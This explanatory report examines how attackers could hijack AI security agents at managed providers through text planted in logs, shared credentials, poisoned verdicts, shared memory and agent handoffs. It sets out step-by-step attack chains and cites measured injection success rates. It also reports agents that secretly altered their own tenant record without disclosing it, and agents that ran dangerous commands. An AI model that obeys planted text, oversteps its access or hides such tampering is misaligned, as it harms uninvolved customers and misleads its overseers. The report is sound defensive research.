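# Cross-customer damage from hijacked AI agents at managed security providers

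## How managed security providers use AI agents

Managed security providers detect and respond to cyberattacks for many customers under contract. They are also called managed security service providers (MSSPs) or managed detection and response (MDR) providers. By 2026, several large providers were using AI agents for this work. A response agent is a language-model system that reads records from a customer's computers and can take defensive action, such as isolating a machine from the network or disabling an account.

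The customer records that AI agents read contain text that outsiders can influence. An attacker who plants instructions or false evidence in one customer's logs might hijack the agent, making it do something its operator never intended. Because the provider also has access to its other customers, the harm might reach organisations that the attacker never touched. No provider or government agency appears to have reported a real case of this cross-customer harm so far. The likelihood of such a case depends on what the agents read, what they are allowed to do, and how closely the provider's work for different customers is connected.

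A managed service provider (MSP) does the broader job of running a customer's general IT, usually through a remote management tool, which is software that lets the provider run commands and install programs on the customer's computers. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, defines an MSP as a firm that installs, manages, operates or maintains IT systems for customers, on site or remotely, and a managed security service provider as an MSP that carries out or assists with cybersecurity risk management. A dental practice, for example, might have a local MSP that sets up its laptops and a separate security provider, perhaps one whose service the MSP resells, that monitors them at night.

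### What a customer hands over

The customer gives its security provider telemetry and permission to act. Telemetry means the logs, alerts and other records that the provider collects from the customer's systems. These records show which programs ran, who logged in and from where, and what email arrived.

What a provider may do on a customer's systems depends on the contract and the service's settings. Sophos, a British security company with one of the largest services of this type, has customers pick one of three modes, which are described in its *MDR threat response*. Under Notify Only, Sophos reports what it sees but cannot contain threats. Under Collaborate, it investigates but waits for written authorisation before it acts. Under Authorize, it contains the threat and informs the customer afterwards. Customers who choose Collaborate can also tick a box that lets Sophos act when none of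 their contacts answers.

Sophos lists the actions its team may take, depending on what the customer has installed: isolate a computer, delete a file, stop a program, disable a user account, force a password reset, block an internet address, pull back delivered email, or open a remote shell to type commands directly on the customer's machine. Most of these cause harm if applied to the wrong target. Sophos also lists reversals for several of them (un-isolate, unblock, enable the account), which make mistakes easier to undo. But a hijacked agent could use these reversals to lift a block that was keeping an intruder out, or to clear an account that the provider had rightly marked as compromised.

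### The path of one alert

Suppose a clerk at a small accountancy firm opens an email attachment, and the word processor then starts a command-line program that contacts an unfamiliar address.

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on the clerk's computer records this. EDR monitors activity such as new processes and network connections, raises an alert when a pattern looks suspicious, and can carry out commands such as isolating the machine. It sends its records to a central log system called a SIEM (security information and event management). According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a SIEM collects logs from across a network, compares them with a baseline of normal activity, and applies rules and filters to find what is unusual. In the clerk's case, it might connect the strange process with a login to the same account from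 another country ten minutes later. Fixed rules can do all of this without a language model.

Managed security providers use AI agents for triage. Elvis Hovor's *Sophos AI Agents* describes two of them. One, the Triage Agent, starts when a new detection appears. It identifies the computers, users, processes and suspicious addresses involved, and links the detection to related ones so that analysts do not get the same case twice. It then checks whether the activity is a penetration test (an attack the customer ordered to test its own defences) and assigns a severity. That severity, based on the agent's first reading of the telemetry, determines whether an analyst needs to look at the case, so a mistake can mean that no person ever sees it.

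If the case goes forward, a Case Investigation Agent takes over, with three sub-agents. One plans the investigation steps. Another runs queries and fetches the results. The third analyses the results, checks the reputation of addresses and files, decodes command lines that the attacker has scrambled, and updates the state of the investigation. The agent repeats this loop, revising the plan as evidence arrives, until it has enough for a report with a verdict, a timeline and recommended actions. Because each result shapes the next query, someone who controls part of what the queries return gets several chances to influence the outcome.

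An analyst may then read the report and act on it, as Hovor says analysts do at Sophos. Alternatively, a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform may run a playbook, which is a predefined series of steps for a given type of event. Or the agent may act itself, using the tools the provider has given it. For the accountancy firm, any of the three might isolate the clerk's computer, end her login sessions and block the address.

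Automated response can go wrong without an attacker. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a badly configured SOAR platform may mistake ordinary user or system behaviour for an incident and isolate the user or system, disrupting the service. An AI response agent can make the same mistake, and because it interprets free text, it may also be hijacked by instructions an attacker has placed in that text.

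### Prompt injection, confused deputies and blast radius

The added problem is indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in data that a model reads while doing its task. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who asks a language model to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden line telling the model to approve the candidate for interview. The candidate needs no access to the recruiter's system, because the recruiter gives the CV to the model. Telemetry can carry planted instructions in the same way, because an attacker chooses the names of the files he drops, the arguments of the commands he runs, and often the user name in a failed login, all of which may end up in the log that the agent reads.

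David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully fixed. He compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can stop SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data strictly apart. A language model, however, receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Training the model and marking which text is data can make it favour the operator's instructions, but in his view the model still has no inherent separation between instructions and data.

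An attacker can hijack an agent without planting instructions in its data. Forged records that make a harmless program look like malware, for example, could lead the agent to take the wrong action.

David C prefers to think of the model as a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. For example, a print service may have permission to write to any folder on a server. A user who isn't allowed to change the payroll file can ask the service to save its output under that file's name, and the service overwrites the payroll. Similarly, an intruder with a foothold on the clerk's laptop cannot disable the managing partner's account, but might trick a response agent that can. Programmers can fix the print service by making it check the user's permissions, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He concludes that an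 injection can do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the model's tools, and advises relying on safeguards outside the model that constrain its actions. One such safeguard is an action gate, which allows, blocks or escalates each action an agent proposes.

He also passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. This rule is hard to apply to a response agent, which must read what attackers leave behind and is useful largely because it has powerful tools while doing so.

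Blast radius is the number of customers and systems that one compromise can affect. A provider's administrator account that works at 300 customers has a blast radius of 300 firms, compared with one for a stolen password to a single firm's firewall. The NCSC and partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States warned in *Protecting Against Cyber Threats to Managed Service Providers and their Customers* (2022) that a vulnerable provider can give attackers a way into many victims' networks, "with globally cascading effects". The advisory came ten months after criminals used Kaseya's remote management tool to spread ransomware to the customers of managed service providers. It concerns human intruders who break into the provider, whereas an attacker who hijacks an agent might not need to break into the provider.

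### How much the agents do unaided in 2026

The available figures come from the companies themselves, mostly from launch announcements, and they count different things.

Sophos has published the most detailed figures, from twelve months of operation. Its service defends 40,000 customers, and AI closes 52% of cases from start to finish without human intervention. When the AI has authority to resolve a case, a fully automated response follows 89 seconds after the case is created. Sophos has people supervise high-volume, well-bounded cases without approving each step ("human on the loop"). For high-stakes decisions, where the business impact, the context or an unfamiliar attack calls for judgement, an analyst decides before any action is taken ("human in the loop").

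Sophos does not say how many of the cases in the 52% ended in an action and how many the AI closed as harmless. In Hovor's account, which seems to describe an earlier stage, routine low-severity events are processed automatically while analysts take the actions, so cases closed as harmless may well make up a good part of the figure. Those closures would still be a risk, because an attacker who wants to stay hidden benefits when the agent closes the case on his activity.

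CrowdStrike, an American company, relies more on fixed automation. In March it launched what it calls agentic MDR as part of its managed service, Falcon Complete (CrowdStrike, 2026). Playbooks written by its experts handle known threats, and the *Falcon Complete* data sheet lists isolating computers and terminating malicious processes among their tasks. AI agents mainly speed up triage and investigation. CrowdStrike says analysts decide where automation applies, validate response actions and keep authority over novel or high-impact threats.

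CrowdStrike's median time to contain a threat is one minute, but that figure covers playbooks, the platform's own enforcement and human work together, so it doesn't measure an agent's speed. The triage accuracy of over 98% is the share of the AI's decisions that match those of CrowdStrike's own analysts. It presumably reflects ordinary alerts, and gives little idea of what happens when someone has written the evidence to deceive. The claim of investigations up to five times faster rests on an internal test that compared the agents' average time, 8.5 minutes, with the longest human investigation, 48 minutes, which favors the agents.

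CyberProof, a security company that is part of the IT group UST, launched its agentic service on 7 July 2026. It told reporters that the service can handle up to two-thirds of investigations autonomously (SiliconANGLE, *CyberProof launches agentic MXDR to automate two-thirds of investigations*, 2026), and its own brief gives the figure as "up to 67%". Both figures are maximums, and CyberProof gives no average across customers. According to the brief, human analysts handle complex cases, validate outcomes and guide response decisions. Jonathan Maresky's *Putting AI Agents to Work Without Losing Human Control* adds that people approve high-impact actions and manage exceptions.

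Some smaller providers go further. Pondurance sells a service for mid-sized organisations that it says works entirely autonomously from detection to containment. When the service flags a Microsoft 365 account takeover with high confidence, it can end all the user's sessions, revoke access tokens and force the user to set up multi-factor login again (Help Net Security, *Pondurance MDR Essentials uses autonomous SOC to tackle AI-driven attacks*). In riskier cases it can suspend the account until an analyst has reviewed the matter. Blackpoint Cyber, which sells largely through MSPs, advertises containment of account attacks in as little as 21 seconds, with human oversight (Fairfield, 2026, *Blackpoint Cyber CEO Says New AI SOC Agent Marks Next Evolution*).

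None of these companies says how often its automation isolates the wrong computer or locks out the wrong person. Sophos, CrowdStrike and CyberProof reserve high-impact decisions for people, which leaves open how they measure impact. A rule that assessed each case separately would allow automation to isolate a laptop at each of 400 customers within a minute without human approval, because each isolation is minor on its own, even though the combined impact is large.

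### Why providers share across customers

Organisations use managed security providers mainly to save money. A firm with 50 employees cannot staff a security desk around the clock, and according to the 2022 advisory, many organisations use outside providers to grow without adding staff. Providers keep their prices down by using the same analysts, consoles and agents for all customers. CyberProof advertises that a customer can absorb several acquisitions without adding headcount.

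Playbooks also speed up response. Once experts have written one for a known attack, the provider can run it for any customer facing that attack, without having to work out the response again. Maresky describes a "golden repository" at CyberProof, a master collection of detection rules. Improvements to it spread to many customers' environments, each of which keeps its own tuning. Without the repository, the rules in each environment would be maintained separately and would diverge.

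The third benefit is early warning, which, unlike the first two, uses one customer's data to protect others. If the address that the clerk's computer contacted belongs to a criminal group, the provider has good reason to block it for every customer before the group attacks another. A shared verdict is a judgement like this one, which the provider reaches from one customer's data and reuses for others. Sophos advertises that each customer benefits from what its system learns at every other. CrowdStrike likewise trains its agents on the decisions its analysts make across thousands of investigations a day.

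In September, CrowdStrike (2026) announced a "shared context layer" for its agents, which it described as "a persistent memory across every agent, investigation, and tenant". A tenant is usually one customer's data, systems and permissions on a shared platform, so the description could mean that an agent working for one customer can see what another agent learned while working for a different customer. CrowdStrike may have meant something narrower, because it also referred to one memory "of the environment", which sounds like a single organisation's, and large organisations sometimes have several tenants. It did not specify what the memory stores or what may pass between tenants, and it cautioned that some of the features were still in development.

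Each of these arrangements makes the service cheaper, faster or better informed, but also connects customers who otherwise have nothing to do with one another. Errors can spread through these connections as easily as correct instructions. A mistaken order sent from an analyst's console can reach every customer, a faulty rule in a master repository can spread to the customers that use it, and a false verdict can quickly block a harmless address at thousands of firms.

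## How one customer's data can lead to action at another

To harm one customer through another, an attacker must get text or evidence of his choosing into the records that the provider's agent reads, and the effect must spread through something the customers share. Five kinds of sharing could let it spread.

| Path | What the customers share | Customers within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Shared credential | One login that lets the agent act for many customers | All those the login covers |
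| Mixed context | One model prompt that holds several customers' records | Those whose records are in the prompt |
| Shared verdict | A judgement such as "malicious" that the provider reuses | All those whose systems act on it |
| Learned rule | A memory, playbook or detection rule drawn from one case | All those it applies to, including later customers |
| Handoff | A coordinating agent or remote management tool | All those the agent or tool can act on |

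An attack can use several of these in a row. To show each one separately, this section uses an example provider with three customers: a garden centre with old computers and no IT staff, a law firm, and a private clinic. The attacker wants to disrupt the clinic, whose own defences are good.

### How the attacker gets data in

An attacker would most obviously start by breaking into the weakest customer, which in this example is the garden centre. An ordinary employee's account is enough, because whatever the attacker runs from it ends up in the telemetry.

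The attacker may not need to break in. The law firm's website and remote login page face the internet, and their logs keep parts of what strangers send. Support desks also accept text from strangers. Willison (2025) relays a demonstration against Atlassian, which makes widely used ticketing software. An outsider submitted a support ticket containing planted instructions, an employee asked an AI tool to deal with the ticket, and the model followed the instructions with the employee's privileges. This could copy internal data into the outsider's ticket or change the company's internal records. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* also lists chat transcripts and runbooks (written instructions for handling incidents) among the material that guides operations agents and that attackers can influence.

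An attacker can also sign up as a customer. In September 2025 Huntress, a managed security provider, described how a criminal clicked on one of its search ads, started a trial and installed its monitoring software on the machine he worked from. Huntress's analysts recognised the machine's name from earlier incidents, investigated, and removed the software 84 minutes after he installed it. He seems to have been trying out security products, and nothing suggests that he wanted to mislead Huntress. But for those 84 minutes, a machine he fully controlled was sending telemetry to a company that defends many other organisations. An attacker with a plausible company name and a machine unknown to the provider would presumably go unnoticed for longer.

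### Damage and leaks

Most research on the boundaries between customers concerns leaks, in which one customer's data becomes visible to another. Damage means a change to another customer's systems or protection, such as isolating the clinic's booking server or closing a true alert at the clinic as harmless.

A flaw in Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, an AI agent for running cloud systems, only leaked data. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-29903 · Microsoft · Azure Sre Agent*, the service checked that callers had a valid login token but not that they were entitled to access the organisation whose agent they were contacting. Outsiders could therefore see the commands, reasoning and sensitive credentials of another organisation's agent as it worked. STAR Labs' *Azure SRE Agent* (2026) rates the severity as high for confidentiality, none for integrity (whether an attacker can alter anything)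 and none for availability (whether an attacker can put anything out of service). It lists the flaw as not exploited. An attacker could still cause damage by using a leaked credential, but that would be a second attack.

### One credential for many customers

The shortest path requires an agent whose login covers more than one customer, and a tool that lets the agent specify which customer to act on. A shared login saves the provider from managing a separate one for each customer. An attack at the invented provider would run as follows.

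1. The attacker breaks into the garden centre and leaves text in its logs that resembles a note from the provider's own staff. The note claims that the clinic's booking server is part of the same incident.
2. The garden centre's EDR software raises an alert. The provider's agent opens a case for the garden centre and reads the logs.
3. The agent accepts the claim and calls its isolation tool, naming the clinic as the customer and the booking server as the target.
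4. The tool checks whether the agent's login covers the clinic. It does, so the tool goes ahead.
5. The booking server drops off the network, and the log shows an authorised action by the provider's agent.

The attacker has to know that the clinic uses this provider, which he might learn from a testimonial on the provider's website. He also needs the server's name, unless the agent can look it up.

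The check in step 4 is the weak point. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar check. The researchers gave AI agents a tool for reading hotel bookings and a login that covered three hotels, then assigned each agent to one of the three. The tool correctly checked that the login covered whichever hotel the agent named. In 41 trials, a user gave a plausible business reason for wanting another hotel's figures. The agent requested them from the tool in 26 trials, and the tool returned them every time. The other 15 trials used current GPT-5.6 models, which declined.

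Those requests came from the user. A planted log entry has more in common with another of their tests, in which the instruction sat in a guest's note inside a booking record. It succeeded in 9 of 66 trials, all with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which complied half the time. Baig and colleagues don't rely on such refusals, because they vary with the model, its version and the style of attack. They assume that the attacker controls the agent completely and ask what he can then reach:

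$$\text{Reachable}(p) = \bigcup_{t \in E(p)} \text{Rows}(t)$$

Here *p* is the caller, *E(p)* is the set of customers its login covers, and *Rows(t)* is customer *t*'s data. One successful injection therefore exposes the data of every customer the login covers, whichever one the agent was supposed to be working for.

In other trials the tool offered no way to name a second hotel and rejected every attempt to do so. But in 12 of 56 trials the agent got the other hotel's bookings by tampering with the stored record of which hotel it was serving. None of those agents mentioned the tampering in its answer. The test kept that record in an unprotected file, and Baig and colleagues point out that a cryptographically signed login would have stopped this from working.

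All of these trials involved reading data. It is fairly safe to infer that a tool would also isolate a machine at the wrong customer. If the tool checks only that the login covers the customer, it would allow an isolation request for the same reason it allows a read request. The trials also took place inside one hotel business, with no security provider and no hostile logs.

In two further cases, credentials worked across organisations, though neither case used planted text. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) examines Microsoft's system for giving AI agents their own identities, in which a company can create many agents from one template, or "blueprint". Starting from a stolen administrator account at a parent company, the researchers used the template's credential to take over an agent at a subsidiary, and then gained full control of the subsidiary's accounts. They made changes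 at the subsidiary as well as reading its data, so the demonstration is stronger evidence of possible damage than the hotel trials. But the attacker began with an administrator's powers, which someone planting text in a log would not have.

The other case is a flaw in ServiceNow's platform, which many large organisations use for IT support. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) records that the flaw could let someone without a login impersonate a user and do whatever that user was allowed to do. In October 2025, ServiceNow fixed it on the systems it hosts. According to BeyondMachines, part of the cause was a secret value in the software that was the same for every customer, so anyone who learned it at one organisation had part of what they needed to exploit the flaw at all the others.

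### Several customers' records in one context

A provider might put several customers' records into one prompt, either to save money by judging alerts in batches or to check whether an attack on one customer resembles events at another. The attacker's text is then in the same prompt as other customers' data, which the agent would otherwise have to look up.

Suppose an agent receives ten alerts at once, six from the garden centre and four from the clinic. An attacker has planted text at the garden centre saying that everything in the batch belongs to an authorised security test. If the agent accepts this and closes all ten alerts, it weakens the clinic's protection without touching the clinic's systems. It can do this without the power to isolate machines or disable accounts, as long as it influences which alerts a person sees. An agent with those powers over several customers might also act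 on the wrong customer. This could happen even without an attacker, because all three customers may own a computer called RECEPTION-PC.

Damage through this path requires a prompt that contains several customers' data and an agent whose output affects more than one of those customers. A batch of ten alerts puts at most nine other customers at risk. A search across the provider's whole customer base could put data from far more customers in the same prompt.

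Published tests of shared AI systems mainly measure leaks. *Securing the Agent* (2026) describes a trial with three artificial tenants (finance, engineering and legal) and 300 probes in which a user from one tenant asked for another's documents. A probe counted as a leak if it returned at least one passage the user had no right to see. A system could have no leaks by this measure and still let one tenant's text influence a decision about another. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) describes a test in which each tenant had its own model instance, and no attack prompt extracted another tenant's data. This is evidence for separating tenants, but it doesn't show how often a prompt containing several tenants' data causes errors.

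Leaks can also occur even when customers never share a prompt. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes an attack called PromptPeek, which reconstructs another user's prompt one token at a time through a cache the users share. It also describes how a customer could word a query so that a shared document search returns another customer's private file. Both attacks extract information but don't change the other customer's systems.

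On 1 May 2025 Asana, which makes project management software, released a server that let customers connect their AI assistants to Asana through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to tools and data. Because of a bug, apparently present from the start, people using the connection might have seen data from other organisations. Asana found the bug on 4 June, took the server offline, and on 16 June notified customers who might be affected. UpGuard (2025), quoting Asana's notice, reports that no outside attack was involved and that there was no sign anyone had exploited the bug or viewed the data. The exposure stayed within each user's access scope, but TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* notes that it could have included discussions and uploaded files.

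The Asana case is good evidence that the separation between customers in an AI connector can fail unnoticed for nearly five weeks. However, nobody planted instructions to hijack an agent, and no AI agent changed anything at another organisation. The claim that mixing customers' data in a model's context can lead to damage at a second customer is still an inference, based on how models generally treat planted text.

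### A verdict that other customers act on

The attacker can still reach the clinic even if the provider separates its customers properly, so that each has its own agent with a login that works nowhere else, and no prompt contains two customers' records.

1. At the garden centre, he runs a crude piece of malware that repeatedly contacts an innocent address. The address belongs to a small software company whose online service both the law firm and the clinic use.
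2. The garden centre's agent finds real malware and sees the address it keeps contacting. It concludes that the address is the attacker's control server.
3. The provider adds the address to a list of malicious addresses that it keeps for all its customers.
4. Automation at the law firm and the clinic, each using its own login, reads the list and blocks the address.
5. The law firm can't open its case files, and the clinic can't see its appointments.

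Every credential in this example works as it should. The garden centre's agent read only the garden centre's data, so even the strict limit in Baig and colleagues' formula holds. The clinic's automation changed only the clinic's settings, which it had permission to do. A check on logins would find nothing wrong, because the error is in the verdict. A filter that looks for commands hidden in logs would not detect the attack either, because the attacker only had to create misleading evidence and didn't need to plant any instructions.

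The attack works only if the provider reuses a verdict without confirming it elsewhere and other customers' systems act on it without a person's approval. The attack can then reach every customer that receives the verdict, but it harms only those that depend on the blocked address, file or program. If the provider exempts well-known services from blocking, the attacker would have to pick something more obscure that the target relies on.

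A false "safe" verdict can hide an attack on another customer. The attacker might run a remote access program at the garden centre in a way that looks like routine maintenance, until the agent judges it harmless. If the provider reuses that judgement, the same program may raise no alarm when he later runs it at the clinic. The clinic notices nothing at the time, whereas a wrongly blocked service soon brings complaints.

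Two sources support the first half of the chain, in which an attacker uses data to steer an agent. A Help Net Security report on a survey of AI in IT operations describes telemetry manipulation, in which an attacker who can influence metrics and logs steers an agent's response without touching the model. *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (Coker, 2026) describes a similar technique that tricks AI agents with fake reports.

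The second half of this path, in which a finding at one customer leads to action at others, is ordinary practice. A criminal ran a trial of Huntress's product on his machine, and Huntress used the telemetry to find 20 more compromised accounts among those it monitors. It also traced access to more than 2,471 accounts over two weeks from the infrastructure he used, and built new detections for that infrastructure. This helped protect people who had no connection to his machine. The evidence in that case was true, and analysts had examined it. Nobody appears to have published a test in which false evidence at one customer produced a verdict that then caused damage at another, so the complete path is an inference from parts that each exist.

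### A lesson from one case applied to all

A shared verdict concerns one address, file or program. A provider may also keep a more general lesson from a case, such as a note in the agent's memory, a new playbook step or a detection rule. For example, the garden centre's agent might record that scripts launched by a particular backup program are harmless. If the provider applies that lesson to every customer, an attacker at the clinic can avoid detection by using the same backup program to launch scripts that no agent has seen before.

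A false lesson from one customer's data can lead to action at another only if it gets into a store that serves both, survives any review, and comes up again in a relevant case. It can affect every customer the store serves, including some who sign up months later. CyberProof's master collection of detection rules and the shared agent memory CrowdStrike has announced could carry such a lesson, depending on what each company lets into them.

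*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text planted in one task could make an agent act for an attacker in later ones. The agents carried out series of tasks involving office work, travel, banking and Slack messages. Each task began with a fresh context, so only the memory system could carry information from one task to the next. The researchers planted the attacker's text once, in a tool result during the first task. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later task in 15% to 46% of series, depending on which of five memory systems it used. After an automated process refined the text for each memory system, the range rose to 30% to 71%.

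The planted text also spread, because an agent that retrieved it and acted on it sometimes copied it into new memories. Deleting the original entry would therefore not always have been enough to remove it. Yang and colleagues suggest that several such entries can make an instruction look like an established requirement.

The experiments compared separate kinds of work, not separate customers. Text that targeted one kind, such as banking, influenced other kinds less often. The effect also weakened when the memory already held about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation. The agent then never carried out the attacker's aim when it used the memory system Letta, but with another system, Memora, it still did so at least once in 45% of series. A security provider's memory would contain far more than 50 sessions, which should make any one false entry less likely to surface. But a suspicious script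 at the garden centre looks much like one at the clinic, so the results from within one kind of work may be the better guide.

The evidence on memory shared between users is more direct. *SMSR* (2026) notes that when several users share one memory store, one user's interactions can affect later responses to everyone else. It cites an earlier attack, MINJA, which planted its entries about 98% of the time in tests with shared GPT-4 and Claude agents. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found that agents which write and retrieve memories more aggressively are easier to exploit, and that existing prompt-injection defences do not cover memory poisoning.

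Researchers have shown that planted text can persist in memory and that it can pass between users of a shared store. It is an inference that the same could happen to customers of a security provider, and that a poisoned memory could lead an agent to wrongly isolate a machine or miss an intrusion.

Playbooks and runbooks carry a similar risk. The survey that Help Net Security describes includes attacks that corrupt the runbooks and incident histories an agent consults, which pushes its diagnosis towards the answer the attacker wants. Other attacks in the survey flood the same collection with documents designed to make the agent refuse to proceed. If several customers depend on one collection, that flood could stall the response to an incident at any of them.

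The delay between cause and effect makes this path hard to investigate. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that an agent can keep acting on a false premise long after the source is gone. By the time the clinic is harmed, the garden centre may have replaced its computers or moved to another provider.

### A finding passed to a more powerful system

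Some providers may give each customer its own agent and put a coordinating agent above them. The coordinating agent collects their findings and decides what to do across customers. A customer-level agent might also pass its finding to the provider's remote management tool, which runs a command or installs a fix. In both designs, an agent with narrow permissions can set off actions it could not take itself.

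The agent at the garden centre might copy a claim from the planted text into its case report. The coordinating agent then treats the claim as a finding from the provider's own system, with no sign that it came from a log entry the intruder wrote. If the coordinator trusts the report and can act at the clinic, the attacker can cause it to act there. The attack fails if the coordinator checks the claim against the clinic's own records or has no authority there.

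Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, a company that secures online business software, demonstrated the handoff in ServiceNow's AI product, Now Assist. Using an account that could submit support tickets but not read other people's, he filed a ticket with instructions hidden in its description. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket, the agent followed the instructions and called on a second agent that could read and change records. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into Costello's ticket, where he could read them. In other tests, Costello got agents to email data out and to give a malicious user the administrator role.

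ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. The attack worked because agents on the same channel could find and enlist one another by default, and because they ran with the privileges of the administrator who had started the task. ServiceNow told Costello that this behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation. He told The Hacker News (2025) that it was expected under certain default settings and was not a bug in the AI. AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, so it has an interest in publicising the problem, but its account of the settings is specific enough for a ServiceNow customer to check.

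Of the documented cases, Costello's ServiceNow attack most resembles the hijacking of a response agent, because planted text led one agent to enlist another and changed records and permissions. But the attack stayed within one ServiceNow customer, and it needed tools that could run without a person approving each action.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested attacks on a system of six agents. Injection through messages between agents succeeded in 31% of attempts. Attacks that cascaded from one agent through the system succeeded in 28% and did the most harm per success. The attacker controlled some of the content that at least one agent read but none of the agents, like someone writing to the garden centre's logs. However, the six agents were not working for separate customers.

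No one seems to have published a demonstration of the last step, in which an agent's false finding leads to action through a remote management tool. The potential harm depends on which commands the tool accepts from the agent. An attacker gains little if the agent can only use the tool to collect more logs, but if it can send any command to any computer, the attacker could delete files or install programs at several customers at once, such as a garden centre, a law firm and a clinic.

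## How often planted log text takes over an agent

To reach a second customer, an attacker usually has to mislead the agent that reads the first customer's data. Researchers have measured how often text planted in logs does this, and their results range from 0% to 100%. Part of that spread comes from differences between models, and much of the rest comes from the wording of the planted text, the agent's task and tools, and what the researchers counted as a success. Each experiment took place inside a single organisation or test system, so none measured how often an attack spreads from one customer to another.

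### Agents that only give advice

The simplest agents read log entries and report what they find to an analyst. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, in this role. Their attacker, who has no login, sends a malicious request to a public website and puts his text in a field that the site records, such as the requested URL or the browser name.

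The model had to label log entries as harmless or malicious, summarise them, or recommend a response. Pandey and Bhujang tested each task with four types of planted text and four levels of defence, for a total of 48 conditions. Each condition had 200 artificial log entries, 120 of them malicious, and every malicious entry carried planted text.

Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never made the model label a malicious entry as harmless. False claims of authority, written to look like notes from the security team, did so for 68% of malicious entries when the model had no defences. A third type imitated the log's structure, so that the entry seemed to end and a verdict seemed to follow. It worked on only 17% of labels but 96% of summaries.

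Those summaries usually left the attack out, played it down or described it as needing no action. Few called it harmless, so a monitoring program that searched only for explicit "benign" verdicts would have missed nearly all of them. An analyst with a long queue might have missed them too, because a dull summary gives little reason to open the raw log.

The defences marked log fields as untrusted data, filtered suspicious phrases, or forced the answer into a fixed template. The average attack success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with the strongest. But these averages include two types of planted text that rarely or never worked. Against the strongest defence, an attacker who chose the best type for each task would still have succeeded with 33% of labels, 38% of summaries and 20% of recommendations.

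The model is old, the logs were artificial, and the agent had no tools. Pandey and Bhujang also showed how quickly such results go out of date. Their simulator, based on earlier research, predicted that blunt orders would fool an undefended model 92% of the time when it labelled log entries, but the actual rate was zero.

Two other tests of log-reading assistants found very different average attack success rates. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of which contained planted text. The attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average, and layered defences cut this to 8.4%. One of the four attack goals was to create false alarms, which can lead a response agent to isolate a healthy machine. The Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* describes 2,250 runs with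 five open models, in which planted text succeeded 16.1% of the time. Each average depends heavily on which attacks and conditions the researchers included, so the gap between 16.1% and 83.4% is weak evidence about which models are safer.

### Agents that can run commands

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models by asking them to investigate faults in a system hosted on Amazon's cloud. The models could read logs and issue commands, which the test software intercepted before they took effect. Shah planted 32 attacks in the logs. Some were blunt orders, and others looked like routine repair notes that cited an invented internal procedure. Anyone whose input causes an application error could plant such text, because applications usually log the input along with the error.

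Shah ran each attack against each model five times, for 160 trials per model. Shah also ran 50 trials per model on logs that contained realistic errors but no attack.

| Model | Ran the planted command word for word | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
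| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The first column, the main result, understates the risk for several models. Devstral 2 copied the planted command in 15.6% of trials but ran some dangerous command in 57.5%, compared with 4% on harmless logs. Sonnet 4.6 never copied the planted command, and Shah puts the upper limit of its true rate on these attacks at 2.3%. But it ran other dangerous commands in 31 of the 160 attack trials and in none of the 50 trials with harmless logs, so the planted text probably influenced it.

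Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands slightly more often on harmless logs than on poisoned ones. Much of its risky behaviour may therefore have been unrelated to the attacks.

Recognising an attack did not always stop a model from acting on it. Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted text in 115 trials (72%). Gemini 2.5 Pro once identified a planted command as suspicious and removed the web address that would have received stolen data, but still issued the rest of the command. This would have changed a production setting if the test software had not intercepted it.

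An instruction to investigate and report without fixing anything cut the rate of copied commands to below 2% for seven of the eight models, although Llama still ran them in 30% of trials. A managed security provider could use this instruction while an agent investigates, but a response agent eventually has to act.

Shah identified dangerous commands by matching text patterns and had not checked how accurate the patterns were. The test also let the models issue any command, so Shah treats the results as an upper bound for agents with narrower tools.

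Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025; presented at USENIX Security 2026) tested agents that diagnose faults in IT systems in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*. Their automated attack needs only a public website, to which a program sends malformed requests until its text lands in the error logs. The many errors also trigger the alert that starts the agent.

The planted text offers a plausible cause for the errors instead of telling the agent to abandon its task. It also suggests a fix that would weaken the system, such as moving a service back to a version with known security holes. The agent proposed the attacker's fix in 107 of 120 trials (89.2%). The trials covered GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two agent designs and two demonstration applications. Ordinary prompt injection, planted in the same places, never worked.

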